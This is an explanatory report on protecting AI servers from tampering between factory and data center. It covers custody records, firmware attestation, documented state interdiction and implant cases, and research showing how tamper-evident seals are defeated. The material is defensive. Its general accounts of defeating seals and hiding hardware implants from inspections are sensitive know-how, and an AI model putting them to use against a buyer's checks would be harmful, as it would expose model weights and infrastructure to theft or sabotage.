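# Chain of custody and tamper-evident logistics for AI servers, from factory to data center

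## A server's route from factory to data center, and what custody means

Chain of custody is a complete, checkable record of who held an item at every moment, with evidence that nobody else had access to it. Courts rely on it for blood samples and seized drugs, and buyers of sensitive equipment rely on it for goods travelling from the factory to the place of use. These buyers also use tamper-evident logistics, which means packing, sealing and transporting goods so that opening or altering them leaves a visible trace.

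AI servers are the computers that train and run large AI models. A server in use holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Someone who alters a server before delivery may be able to copy the weights later without entering the data center.

### Theft, covert alteration and the adversary

A thief who takes a new server off a truck gets expensive hardware but no model weights, because the developer has not loaded any yet. The buyer notices that the shipment is short and calls the police and the insurer.

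In a covert alteration, an attacker diverts the shipment, changes something inside the server, repacks it and sends it on. This is called interdiction, and states have done it. Hardware or firmware that the attacker adds to gain access or control is called an implant. The shipment arrives complete and the server works, as the attacker wants it to, so most buyers would not find out. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, observed that most organizations look only at the visible state of a device and accept the rest without any technical check. A buyer therefore discovers an alteration only if someone arranged beforehand for it to leave evidence and someone then looks for that evidence. The attacker's aim may also be sabotage rather than copying. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists malicious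 modification and sabotage alongside theft as threats to American AI assets.

How strong the custody evidence must be depends on who might tamper with the servers. For the most capable AI models, the usual benchmark is Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on a scale that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, introduced in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the adversary that SL5 must withstand as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure, and access the state has built up over decades. Their methods include supply chain compromise, as well as insiders, physical intrusion and network attacks.

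An operation of that size could buy the same model of rack and practise opening it. It could also copy the labels and packaging, or get someone hired at a freight company years before the order goes out. A safeguard that stops a warehouse thief may not stop an operation like this. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, and is more specific about the adversary than about transport. Its supply-chain section contains nine controls, most of which refer to older NIST guidance, and none sets rules for how equipment should be transported.

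### The stages of the route

The route begins with the server's components. NVIDIA, the leading supplier of AI processors, owns no chip plants. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell it memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. These firms pass one another wafers, then packaged chips, then finished circuit boards. For its GB200 generation, NVIDIA supplied server makers with a complete board carrying the GPU (the processor that does most of the AI computation), a CPU (an ordinary processor), memory and power circuits. NVIDIA also supplied the switch tray and the copper backplane that connects the parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start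 in September*.

NVIDIA (2026) says more than 350 factories in 30 countries contribute to Vera Rubin, its newest platform. A single server's parts come from many of these factories, though not all. Security failures at this stage are also the hardest to make up for later. An attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms (Thiergart et al.). A custody record that starts at the server factory does not cover chip manufacturing.

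The server is then assembled in stages, which many manufacturers number from 1 to 12, though what each level includes varies. In GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, L6 is a bare system with a motherboard, chassis, power supply and cooling, but possibly no processors or memory. By L10, workers have added processors, memory, drives and network cards to make a complete server that can start up by itself. Depending on the order, the factory may also load firmware and an operating system at this stage, before running the server under heavy load to expose weak parts. L10 is therefore the first stage at which a record can track a whole server, but many people at this stage also have good reason to open the server and write software to it.

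NVIDIA may be taking over more of this work. J.P. Morgan expected it to ship fully assembled L10 units from Vera Rubin onward, according to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*. That plan was unofficial, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* still treated it as market rumor. The design has changed, however, and in July 2026 NVIDIA described a Vera Rubin unit with no cables, fans or hoses inside, which cut assembly time from hours to one minute. The unit therefore spends less time open on a bench, but it can presumably also be taken apart quickly, so even a short gap in the custody record could give an intruder enough time to tamper with it.

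At L11 the manufacturer installs the servers in a rack, connects power, network and cooling, and tests the complete rack. At this stage "server" can mean either the whole rack or one removable compute tray in it. NVIDIA describes the GB300 NVL72, the rack-scale system of the generation before Vera Rubin, as combining 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Lenovo Press lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays in each rack, so each compute tray carries four GPUs and two CPUs. Each compute tray also has its own network adapters, a drive for the operating system and four more drives for temporary data, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. An order for one "server" may therefore mean 18 of them, shipped as an assembled rack.

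One seal on the crate covers all 18 trays inside, so breaking it puts every tray in doubt. If the record lists only the rack, it cannot show that somebody exchanged a tray. The factory does produce useful paperwork at this point, such as the full rack test report that Supermicro, another server maker, includes in its integration process. L12, the last level, joins several racks into a cluster, partly at the factory and partly on site.

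The rack then leaves the factory in a closed crate with a packing list, a waybill and a customs declaration. Trucking firms, cargo handlers and customs officers may each hold it, and customs may lawfully open it. It may also pass through other companies, since many of NVIDIA's end customers buy through a string of manufacturers, integrators and distributors. Governments sometimes add another holder through export law. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* describes a US licence of February 2026 that allows small shipments of H200 chips to certain customers in China if the chips are first inspected in the United States. That condition does not apply to deliveries to American AI companies.

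If the building is not ready, the crate goes into storage, and a warehouse operator takes responsibility for it. Nobody has much reason to open a crate there, so an unexplained opening is easier to recognize than one on an assembly line, provided somebody is checking.

At installation, a crew unpacks the rack and connects it to power, coolant and the network. By then, several companies may have a reason to be in the room. Dell built and tested the first GB300 NVL72 before delivering it to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The building belonged to a third company, Switch, which acted as data center host, according to PC Gamer's *Racks packing Nvidia's newest and shiniest AI supercomputer Blackwell Ultra cards*. An AI developer that rents such a rack would be a fourth party, and the model weights at risk would belong to it.

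The route continues after a server reaches the data center, because parts fail. A technician can pull out a GB300 tray without draining the coolant and slide in a replacement, which has made its own trip from a factory or a spare-parts store. The replacement may get less testing than the original did. The supercomputing engineer Glenn K. Lockwood explains in his note *manufacturing level* that the L10 checks can run on a single server, but rack and cluster tests may disturb neighboring machines that are still working. The failed tray travels back with its drives unless the operator removes them, so someone who steals it on the return trip can get the owner's data as well as the hardware.

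### Custody, integrity and authenticity

A handover occurs each time responsibility for the equipment passes from one holder to the next. A custody break is any interval in which access to the equipment is unrecorded, unexplained or contradicted by the evidence, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. Provenance is broader than custody. Boyens and colleagues define it as the comprehensive history of a device from its creation onward, including changes to the device or its components. Provenance therefore includes the replacement of a network card, even if the server never left a locked room.

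Custody concerns who had access to an item. Integrity concerns whether anyone has changed it without authority, and authenticity concerns whether it is the item it is supposed to be. Boyens and colleagues treat authenticity as part of integrity. They say a device has integrity only if it is genuine and every change to it was authorized and expected. Keeping integrity and authenticity separate is useful here because one can fail without the other.

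Suppose a driver leaves a compute tray in an open yard overnight on its way from Taiwan to Texas. Nobody goes near it, and the tray is genuine and unchanged, but custody has failed because the buyer has no way of knowing that nobody went near it.

Now suppose guards watch the tray all the way, but an engineer at the factory, properly listed as its holder at the time, has loaded doctored firmware. Custody is unbroken and the tray is authentic, but its integrity has been lost. Or the tray may have been a counterfeit with a copied serial number before the record began. Everyone who carried it can account for it and nobody has changed it since, so custody and integrity hold from that point on, but the tray is not authentic.

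A perfect record therefore offers little protection against a dishonest person listed in it, though it narrows down who could have made a change and when. An inspection can catch tampering by an authorized holder, but only in the parts and properties it examines.

### The parts that security checks depend on

Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips that starts and controls the hardware. A server has many pieces of firmware, including in its main board, drives, and network adapters. Firmware matters to an attacker because it has deep control over the hardware and can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

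The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on the server's main board that runs even when the main processors are off. Operators use it to restart the server remotely, monitor its temperature or install new firmware. An intruder who controls it may be able to do the same.

A digital signature lets a recipient check where a file came from and whether it has changed. The maker's software reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and computes the signature from that hash with a private key that only the maker holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Verification fails if the file has changed, and forging a new signature without the private key is impractical. A harmful file can still pass the check if an attacker steals the key or persuades someone at the company to sign the file.

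The recipient also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a key to a named company or device. The recipient still has to trust whoever signed the certificate, so it must start with some key that it accepts without relying on another certificate.

Inside the machine, that starting point is the root of trust, a small, protected part that holds secret keys and that the other security checks depend on. For example, it can verify the signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run, and that firmware can then verify the next piece.

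A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardized security component, often a separate chip, that can serve as part of this root. It keeps private keys inside itself and records what the server loads as it starts. For each piece of software the server computes a hash m, and the TPM updates a stored value:

new value = H(old value ‖ m)

H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining the two inputs end to end. Changing any piece of firmware, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value. The TPM can sign that value together with a fresh random number from the person checking, so that an attacker cannot replay an old answer. This signed report on the machine's state is called an attestation. It covers only what the server measured, so it may not reveal an extra chip that reads signals on a wire.

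Custody still matters for a server with such parts, because a crew that diverted a crate and had it overnight would attack the hardware physically. NVIDIA advertises encrypted links and hardware attestation across a whole Vera Rubin rack, "to ensure the system is tamper-proof". Thiergart and colleagues are less confident about commercial hardware. Writing about Blackwell, the previous generation, they note that its memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the CPU, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

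## Documented cases of states altering equipment before delivery

A state can alter equipment before delivery by interdicting the shipment, by having an implant built in while a genuine manufacturer makes the product, or by owning or impersonating the supplier. The evidence for interdiction and for false suppliers is strong. The best-known account of a state inserting implants at a factory is Bloomberg's reporting on Supermicro server boards, which the companies and officials concerned deny. A perfect custody record would have exposed the interdictions, but not an implant from the factory or a supplier who worked for the attacker.

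Ordinary criminals on the same routes want the hardware itself. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes cargo thefts, and its *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* covers alleged smuggling.

### Soviet implants in embassy typewriters

In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered, in a search it called Project GUNMAN, that Soviet intelligence had been reading what secretaries typed at the US embassy in Moscow. This is the best-documented case of its kind. Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), a history published by the NSA, draws on internal reports and on interviews with the people who worked on the project.

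Sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters contained implants, thirteen at the U.S. embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The first went to Moscow in October 1976 and the last in January 1984, so the Soviets used them for about eight years. Each implant sat inside a metal bar that looked solid. It picked up magnetic disturbances from the moving parts that positioned the type, turned them into a code for each character, and sent the code by radio in very short bursts. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour.

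Soviet intelligence most likely altered the typewriters while Soviet customs officials had them. This is an inference. FBI investigators could not establish when the sixteen machines had arrived, where they had stood or who had used them. The State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years, and its staff changed posts about as often. There was no sign that an American had helped.

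The embassy did not find the implants itself. In 1978 a technician examined its typewriters, but he X-rayed only the motor and power components because he assumed any modification would be there. The implants of the time, however, ran on batteries. The Soviets could also switch the implants off when inspectors came, and they hid the transmissions among Soviet television signals.

An ally warned the United States in 1983 after finding a bug in its own Moscow embassy. Maneki does not name the country, but the Crypto Museum identifies it as France and the bugged machine as a teleprinter. The NSA then decided to replace almost everything at the US embassy that plugged into a wall and to examine the old equipment in the United States. About 25 people searched it, starting with the cryptographic machines, where many of them expected to find something, and then moving on to the typewriters. On the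 evening of July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a power switch, X-rayed the whole typewriter and saw the circuits in the bar. He later attributed the find to luck. The next morning his colleagues still argued over whether the circuits were a bug, since some typewriter models had memory circuits of their own.

The new equipment had to reach Moscow without also being altered. In trailers on the NSA campus, staff tested each item, X-rayed it, took it apart and recorded its peculiarities so that later examiners could check it against the record. They coated components with a material that would reveal tampering and sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce. Burlap wrapping marked the crates as diplomatic cargo, which exempted them from Soviet customs inspection. The staples in the burlap and the seals on the straps had microscopic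 markings. Light sensors inside the trailers recorded the date whenever someone opened a door.

Military couriers took the shipment to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, where the loading crane was broken. The plane was due to leave in three hours, and the team rented another crane because it did not want to store the equipment at the base. Two cleared couriers flew with the equipment to Frankfurt. American personnel guarded it in a warehouse there because the embassy in Moscow had no room for ten tons at once, and Lufthansa flights carried it to Moscow in stages. The crates stood overnight in the embassy attic, where an NSA employee installed alarms and ran the wires down to the Marine guards.

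As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with any of the equipment. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which precautions mattered or whether the Soviets tried to interfere. The agency kept the operation secret and timed it for spring, when the embassy usually received large deliveries. Protecting the ten tons of equipment also required presidential approval and a 100-day deadline, and the NSA could obtain only 50 of the 250 typewriters the embassy needed.

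A complete custody record would have cast suspicion on every typewriter that passed through Soviet customs, because it would have shown a period when each was in Soviet hands with no American present. But the record could not have identified the sixteen with implants, and the NSA needed X-rays and a clean typewriter for comparison to find them.

### Network equipment diverted by the NSA

The NSA has altered equipment in transit. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an item by an NSA manager in an internal newsletter, describes the process. The agency and its partners intercept servers, routers and other network devices on their way to a target and redirect them to a secret location. Employees there install a beacon, an implant that later contacts the NSA over the network, then repackage the device and send it on to its original destination. The manager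 called these "some of the most productive" operations of the hacking unit that ran them, and described one beacon that made contact after several months and gave the agency a way into the surrounding network.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the document in 2014 in his book *No Place to Hide*, and Der Spiegel printed a fuller version in January 2015. It is very strong evidence that the NSA intercepted and altered shipments, because the people doing the work were describing it to colleagues, but it gives few other details. The manager did not say how many devices were involved or how long a package spent at the secret location, and did not mention any failures. Maass, in *Core Secrets*, noted that the document also left out how the packages were intercepted, and that other NSA papers raised the possibility that clandestine agents intercepted equipment and installed the implants in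 the field. If they did, the equipment may never have left its normal route.

A photograph with the document shows people opening a box with the logo of the network equipment maker Cisco. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* says the document identified no specific Cisco products, implant techniques or new vulnerabilities. Cisco therefore had nothing to patch, and its customers had little to look for. According to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*, Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, objected in a blog post, and its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama.

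Cisco also began shipping some equipment to decoy addresses, according to *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015). This makes a shipment harder to pick out if the attacker selects targets by the name on the label. It doesn't protect a customer whose order the attacker has learned about in some other way, and it doesn't reveal whether someone has opened the box.

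A perfect custody record would have revealed the diversion, because the device spent time with people outside the authorized chain of custody. An ordinary shipping record might have missed it, since a cooperating carrier or customs office could have entered the detour as a routine delay. The manager credited unnamed partners in the intelligence community with supporting the operations. The buyer therefore needs some evidence that does not come from whoever held the device in transit.

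### Recent cases, including AI servers

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing sources in the semiconductor industry, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of servers with NVIDIA or AMD chips to learn whether buyers were passing the servers on to China. *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*, Garattoni's Brazilian account of the report, says some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. A location tracker does not copy the data a server processes, but the access needed to install one inside a server would also allow someone to install more harmful hardware.

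A case from October 2026 involves no known state, but it shows how an implant can get around a device's own security. Ledger makes small devices that store cryptocurrency keys. It confirmed that units sold by CryptoBilis, a reseller in Southeast Asia, contained an added circuit that captured the owner's recovery phrase during setup and sent it over the mobile network. The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026) gives outside estimates of more than $86 million in losses, a figure Ledger has not verified. The implant left the device's protected chip and operating system unchanged, so a check of those two parts alone would have found nothing wrong.

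Trezor, a competitor, first said it had no evidence of tampering with its own products. Protos' *Trezor reveals Malaysian reseller sold wallet with spyware* reports that the company later warned customers about a similar implant, which a user had reported in a Trezor device from the same reseller, CryptoBilis. Trezor had not yet examined that device, and it found nothing in four others from CryptoBilis. Checking a few units from a suspect source may therefore miss an altered one. CryptoBilis was also an authorized seller for both brands, so its name in a custody record would have looked normal.

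### The disputed Supermicro chips

Robertson and Riley reported in *The Big Hack* (Bloomberg Businessweek, October 2018) that operatives of a unit of China's People's Liberation Army had inserted tiny chips into Supermicro server boards during manufacture. One official told them that the operation had eventually affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank and government contractors. The article named Apple and Amazon among the victims.

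Both companies denied it, as did Supermicro. Apple (2018) stated that it had investigated repeatedly and never found a malicious chip in any server, had never contacted the FBI about one, and was not under a gag order. It guessed that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and judged the infection accidental. Supermicro (2021) collected the reactions of American officials. The secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence had denied having any evidence for the story, the FBI director had warned officials to "be careful what you read", and the NSA had called itself "befuddled".

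Companies have reasons to deny a breach and governments have reasons to hide an investigation, but any of them could have issued a vague denial. Apple's was so specific that a single altered board, if one ever appeared, would badly embarrass the company.

Supermicro also had an outside firm test a sample of its boards. Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had found no malicious hardware, and that the sample included the type of board shown in the article and boards bought by companies named in it. The result is evidence against widespread tampering, although Supermicro commissioned the test. It is weaker evidence against tampering with a few boards sent to chosen customers.

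In February 2021 the same two reporters published a longer account. According to Data Center Dynamics, they alleged that the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010 because of hidden chips on Supermicro boards, that something similar had happened at Intel in 2014, and that the FBI had opened an investigation in 2012. Supermicro replied that neither the government nor any customer had ever contacted it about such investigations. The NSA told Bloomberg it could not confirm that the incident described to it had occurred.

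Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, pointed out that the new article did nothing to advance the earlier claims about Apple and Amazon and relied heavily on anonymous or secondhand sources. One of the few named sources for the first article had already disavowed it. Hackett accepted that some espionage incident may have taken place. Bloomberg has never retracted the story, but it has not produced an altered board, a recovered chip or a laboratory report that others could check. That is a serious gap for something supposedly present in thousands of servers, and the story should not count as a documented case.

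Skeptics of the Bloomberg story have a weaker case when they question whether such an implant could work. Hudson (2018), in *Modchips of the State*, showed at a security conference that an implant of the alleged kind, aimed at the baseboard management controller, was technically feasible, though he said he did not know whether Bloomberg's sources were telling the truth. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* found the reporting short on technical detail but explained that the controller would be an attractive target because it can install the server's operating system, so someone who controls it can interfere with startup. A buyer therefore has reason to inspect boards for added components whether or not the Bloomberg story is true.

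The evidence is firmer for unwanted functions already present when equipment leaves the factory, though it does not establish that a state put them there. In August 2026 the security firm VulnCheck reported three backdoor-like implants in the firmware of routers made by the Chinese company ZBT. One, found in 20 models, contacted a fixed server and ran whatever commands came back. VulnCheck found the other two in an $88 router bought from an American seller on Amazon under a different brand name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide*. The surveillance seemed to be meant for the Chinese domestic market. Routine testing of cameras for Royal Navy drones also found components sending regular signals to an address in China. TechRadar's *Made in China, flying for Britain* reported no evidence that anyone had taken military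 data.

The implants were in ZBT's own firmware, so guarded transport and a valid manufacturer's signature would not have made those routers safer. Custody records help with this kind of attack only after a buyer has found one bad unit and wants to know which others came from the same line.

### The pagers in Lebanon

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria, and walkie-talkies followed the next day. The attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had handed out the pagers because it believed Israel was listening to its mobile phones. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had designed the pagers and hidden explosive in their batteries.

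Officials told The Washington Post (2024) that Hezbollah bought 5,000 pagers that had been assembled in Israel under Mossad's supervision. Mossad therefore did not need to divert a shipment. It obtained a license to use the brand of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese company. Neither the company nor the saleswoman, whom Hezbollah already trusted, knew of the plan. In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, two retired Mossad agents described the shell companies behind the sale, including one in Hungary.

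Much of this comes from anonymous officials or from former agents proud of the operation, and the accounts differ in places. The agents recalled offering the first batch free as an upgrade, while someone familiar with Hezbollah's inquiry described a salesperson who kept cutting the price. Reuters could not establish where the pagers were made. The accounts agree on the main point, that Israeli intelligence was behind the product.

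The walkie-talkies are the closer parallel to an AI server. Mossad began getting them into Lebanon in 2015, and Hezbollah bought more than 16,000. According to The Washington Post, Israel used them to listen to Hezbollah's communications for nine years while keeping the explosives inside them in reserve.

Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm, and Israeli officials believe that it also took some apart. At some point it noticed that the batteries drained faster than expected, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. The fast drain fits what battery experts told Reuters, which is that the battery delivered only a fraction of the power its weight should have provided. An inspector with a genuine unit for comparison would have had a good chance of noticing this, but none existed because Mossad had invented the model. NSA engineers,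 by contrast, could compare a bugged Selectric with an ordinary one.

Hezbollah's background checks faced a similar problem because the battery and pager looked legitimate online. Shops listed the battery, people discussed it in forums, and Gold Apollo's own website showed the pager. But Reuters later found that a website advertising the pager gave a Hong Kong address for a company that did not exist there or in the city's corporate records.

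In May 2025 The National (2025) reported that Turkish intelligence had intercepted another 1,300 pagers and 710 chargers at Istanbul Airport, in a shipment from Hong Kong to Beirut labeled as food choppers. The cargo had arrived the day before the explosions in Lebanon. A Turkish intelligence official confirmed the details, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Turkey thwarted remote pager attack in Lebanon, officials say* described the devices as rigged with explosives. Turkish intelligence had acted on a tip. The false label might have prompted an inspection without it, but the label alone would not have shown that the pagers were rigged, because someone smuggling harmless pagers to Hezbollah could have used the same one.

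A custody record that began with the seller would not have revealed a problem with the pagers Hezbollah received, because the company it ordered from did supply them. Hezbollah would have called off the purchase if it had known that an Israeli workshop assembled them. A record would have shown this only if it started at assembly and was written by someone independent of the supplier.

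## Tamper-evident seals

A seal is meant to show that entry took place, not to prevent it. A lock delays an intruder, but someone who gets past it may leave no sign. A burglar alarm reports entry at once, which helps only if somebody can respond, and that is often impractical for a crate on a truck. Seals are light and cheap, have no keys to lose and often need no power, but they provide no information until an inspector looks at them.

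Much of what is publicly known about how well seals work comes from the physicist Roger Johnston, who led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later worked with a team of the same name at Argonne National Laboratory. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, objects to the word "tamper-proof" because a seal that nobody could damage would hold no evidence of an attempt. Barrier seals, which shippers often put on truck and container doors, combine a lock and a seal in one device. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, calls them a compromise that is neither the best lock nor the best seal for a given job.

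### The main kinds

Tamper-evident adhesive labels and tapes tear or visibly change when someone peels them off. They suit the lid of a server or the seam of a carton. A label that an attacker can peel off intact and put on another machine is useless as a seal, and ordinary serial-number labels have the same weakness.

Tamper-evident bags can hold a network card or a drive but not a rack. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) describes a bag whose closing tape has several layers of glue that tear apart when someone pulls the tape away. The bag's unique number is printed in the glue, and fine print along the edges would make a cut and repair there visible.

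Wire, strap, cable and bolt seals pass through the hasp of a door or lid and close irreversibly, so the easiest way to remove one is to cut it. Each is stamped with a number. The stronger ones, mostly bolts and cables, also serve as barriers.

A fiber-optic seal uses a loop of optical fiber. The powered version regularly sends a pulse of light around the loop and registers a break if the light does not return. The unpowered version relies on a pattern that is hard to reproduce. An inspector photographs the end of the fiber bundle when applying the seal and again at the next inspection, and the two pictures differ if someone has cut or replaced the bundle. Other random patterns can serve the same purpose, such as glitter in varnish over a screw. Johnston and Warner's *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* lists a prototype that uses beads in a box and is read with a blink comparator,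 which flips between two photographs so that any difference is easy to see.

Other electronic seals watch for light, movement or a change in a magnetic field, and store a record of what they detect.

ISO 17712 is the international standard for seals on freight containers. The current edition, ISO's *Freight containers* (2013), which ISO confirmed in 2023, covers only mechanical seals and sorts them into three classes (indicative, security and high-security) by their construction and resistance to intrusion. A "high-security" seal is hard to force, which helps against a thief with bolt cutters but matters less against interdiction, where the attacker needs to leave the seal looking untouched. Johnston warns against mistaking tests of mechanical strength for an assessment of how someone might defeat a seal. The standard treats seals as one element of a wider security system.

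Server crates are awkward to seal. *Introduction to Security Seals*, guidance from the US military's DoD Lock Program, rates cable and bolt seals as high-strength options for trucks and shipping containers. For crates and pallets, it suggests only a crimped strap with special markings, which it rates as medium-strength.

### The protocol that makes a seal evidence

An unbroken seal on a crate proves very little if nobody knows who applied it or what number it had. Johnston holds that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on its "use protocol", which is everything people do with the seal from purchase to disposal.

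Before any seal reaches a crate, the buyer keeps unused seals in a locked store, counts them, and signs out each one by number. Controlling access to seals is difficult because most manufacturers give away free samples, according to *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002). Used seals need the same care, since discarded ones supply parts for counterfeits.

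A trained person then applies the seal, checks that it has closed, and records its number, the time and the crate. The record should also include close-up photographs. It should travel separately from the crate, because otherwise whoever holds the crate could change both.

At the destination, the inspector should be someone who has not held the goods and doesn't work for anyone who has. The inspector compares the seal with the photographs and with a genuine sample of the same model. Johnston found that most inspectors have no such sample. Some never look at the seal but report that they did. The NSA went further for its 1984 shipment to Moscow, using seals with microscopic markings.

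Someone must also decide in advance what to do when an inspection result is unclear. *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003) reports that about 2 percent of inspected seals are typically doubtful. The causes include manufacturing defects, mistakes in applying the seal, wear, dead batteries, accidental damage and actual tampering. A data center that receives 1,000 sealed crates should therefore expect about 20 that it cannot clear by looking at the seal. If an attacker has opened one crate and the inspector notices something odd about its seal, that crate will be one of roughly 20 with doubtful seals, and the crew waiting to install the racks will be able to offer an innocent explanation for each.

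A workable rule might be that staff move any crate with a doubtful seal to a separate area, keep the seal for laboratory examination, and check every tray as if someone had opened the crate. Staff have to follow the rule even when they are behind schedule. The rule also has to set a threshold for suspicion, and a lower threshold catches more tampering but causes more false alarms. Wrongly accusing a carrier can have serious consequences, so inspectors tend to be reluctant to raise an alarm. For AI servers, the threshold should be low because an extra inspection costs far less than a compromised server.

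### The Los Alamos and Argonne assessments

Johnston's team spent years trying to defeat seals. The team uses "defeat" to mean opening a seal and then resealing the container, with the original seal or a copy, without being detected at inspection. Cutting a seal off without replacing it doesn't count, because the inspector would see that it was missing.

The team reported its results several times as it tested more seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 designs, and *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) extended the work to 94, all of which the team defeated. The seals came from commercial makers and the US government, and most were in widespread use. The largest group was adhesive tapes, with 28 designs, followed by metal cable seals, with 18. Only three designs were electronic.

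A later round brought the total to 198 designs. The abstract of *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) calls these 198 seals "additional", but 198 must be the running total, because adding it to the earlier 94 would exceed the 244 in the final set. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team again defeated all 244, using tools and methods available to almost anyone.

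| | 94 seals (1996) | 198 seals (2003) | 244 seals (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 132 | 289 | 393 |
| Attacks included in times and costs | all | all | only the fastest on each seal |
| Mean time | 4.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median time | not given | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $126 | $78 |
| Median cost of tools and supplies | not given | $8 | $5 |
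| Correlation of seal price with time, over all attacks | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Share linked to nuclear safeguards | not given | at least 16% | 19% |

The last column counts only the fastest attack on each seal, while the earlier columns average over all attacks, so the fall in the mean from 3.9 to 1.4 minutes does not mean that seals got worse. The times are for one well-practiced person working alone, and they exclude practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack.

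A seal's price had little relation to how long it took to defeat. The correlation was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in defeat time, and in the final set an extra dollar per seal added an average of 0.3 seconds. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, and the set included both cheap labels and expensive electronic seals. Electronic seals did no better partly because inspectors trusted the reading device and accepted seals it reported as good, even those with obvious physical damage.

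Of the 244 designs, 46 were in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. The 16 percent for the earlier set also includes seals that were only under serious consideration.

### How much the results prove

Johnston explains how the team decided whether these attacks would have fooled a real inspector. Only 7 percent of the 393 attacks, or about 28, went through rigorous blind or double-blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7 percent had informal tests. For 22 percent, the users watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work, and for 30 percent a briefing convinced them. The team judged the remaining 34 percent itself. The claim that every seal was defeated therefore rests less on experiment than the table suggests. The team also invented and patented its own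 seals, which gave it some interest in finding existing ones weak.

Better tests might not have produced better results for the seals, though. Johnston and Garcia point out that inspectors in a test are on high alert and that managers tend to send their best people. Working inspectors have less reason to be suspicious. According to Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices*, most tamper-evident devices get no more than a "once-over".

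Even specialists struggle to detect tampering when nobody has told them what to look for. At a seals conference in 2006, about 70 tamper-detection experts tried to identify which food and drug packages a student on Johnston's team had tampered with, and they did no better than chance. The test used consumer packaging rather than freight seals, but the result is a reason not to rely on an inspector's general experience.

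Better protocols could have hindered the attacks that defeated most of the 244 seals. About 60 percent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people applied and inspected the seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27 percent had countermeasures that were feasible but more complicated or expensive. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks on the seal they are checking and to have handled samples of attacked seals. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) adds that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security program has failed.

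The share of attacks that closer inspection could catch depends on how thorough it is. Johnston and Garcia graded the 289 attacks by the most thorough inspection each would evade: the usual inspection, a careful look at the outside, a careful look at both the outside and the inside, or laboratory forensics. They put about 15 percent in the last grade because they could identify no method that would reveal them. Some form of inspection should catch the other 85 percent, but some of those attacks would be found only in a laboratory. Few buyers will send every seal to a laboratory, though they could send a random sample and any that look doubtful.

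The adversary that SL5 describes has years to rehearse, so the practice these attacks require is little protection against it. Secret markings, trained inspectors and laboratory checks are better defenses because they raise the chance of detecting even a crew that has practiced.

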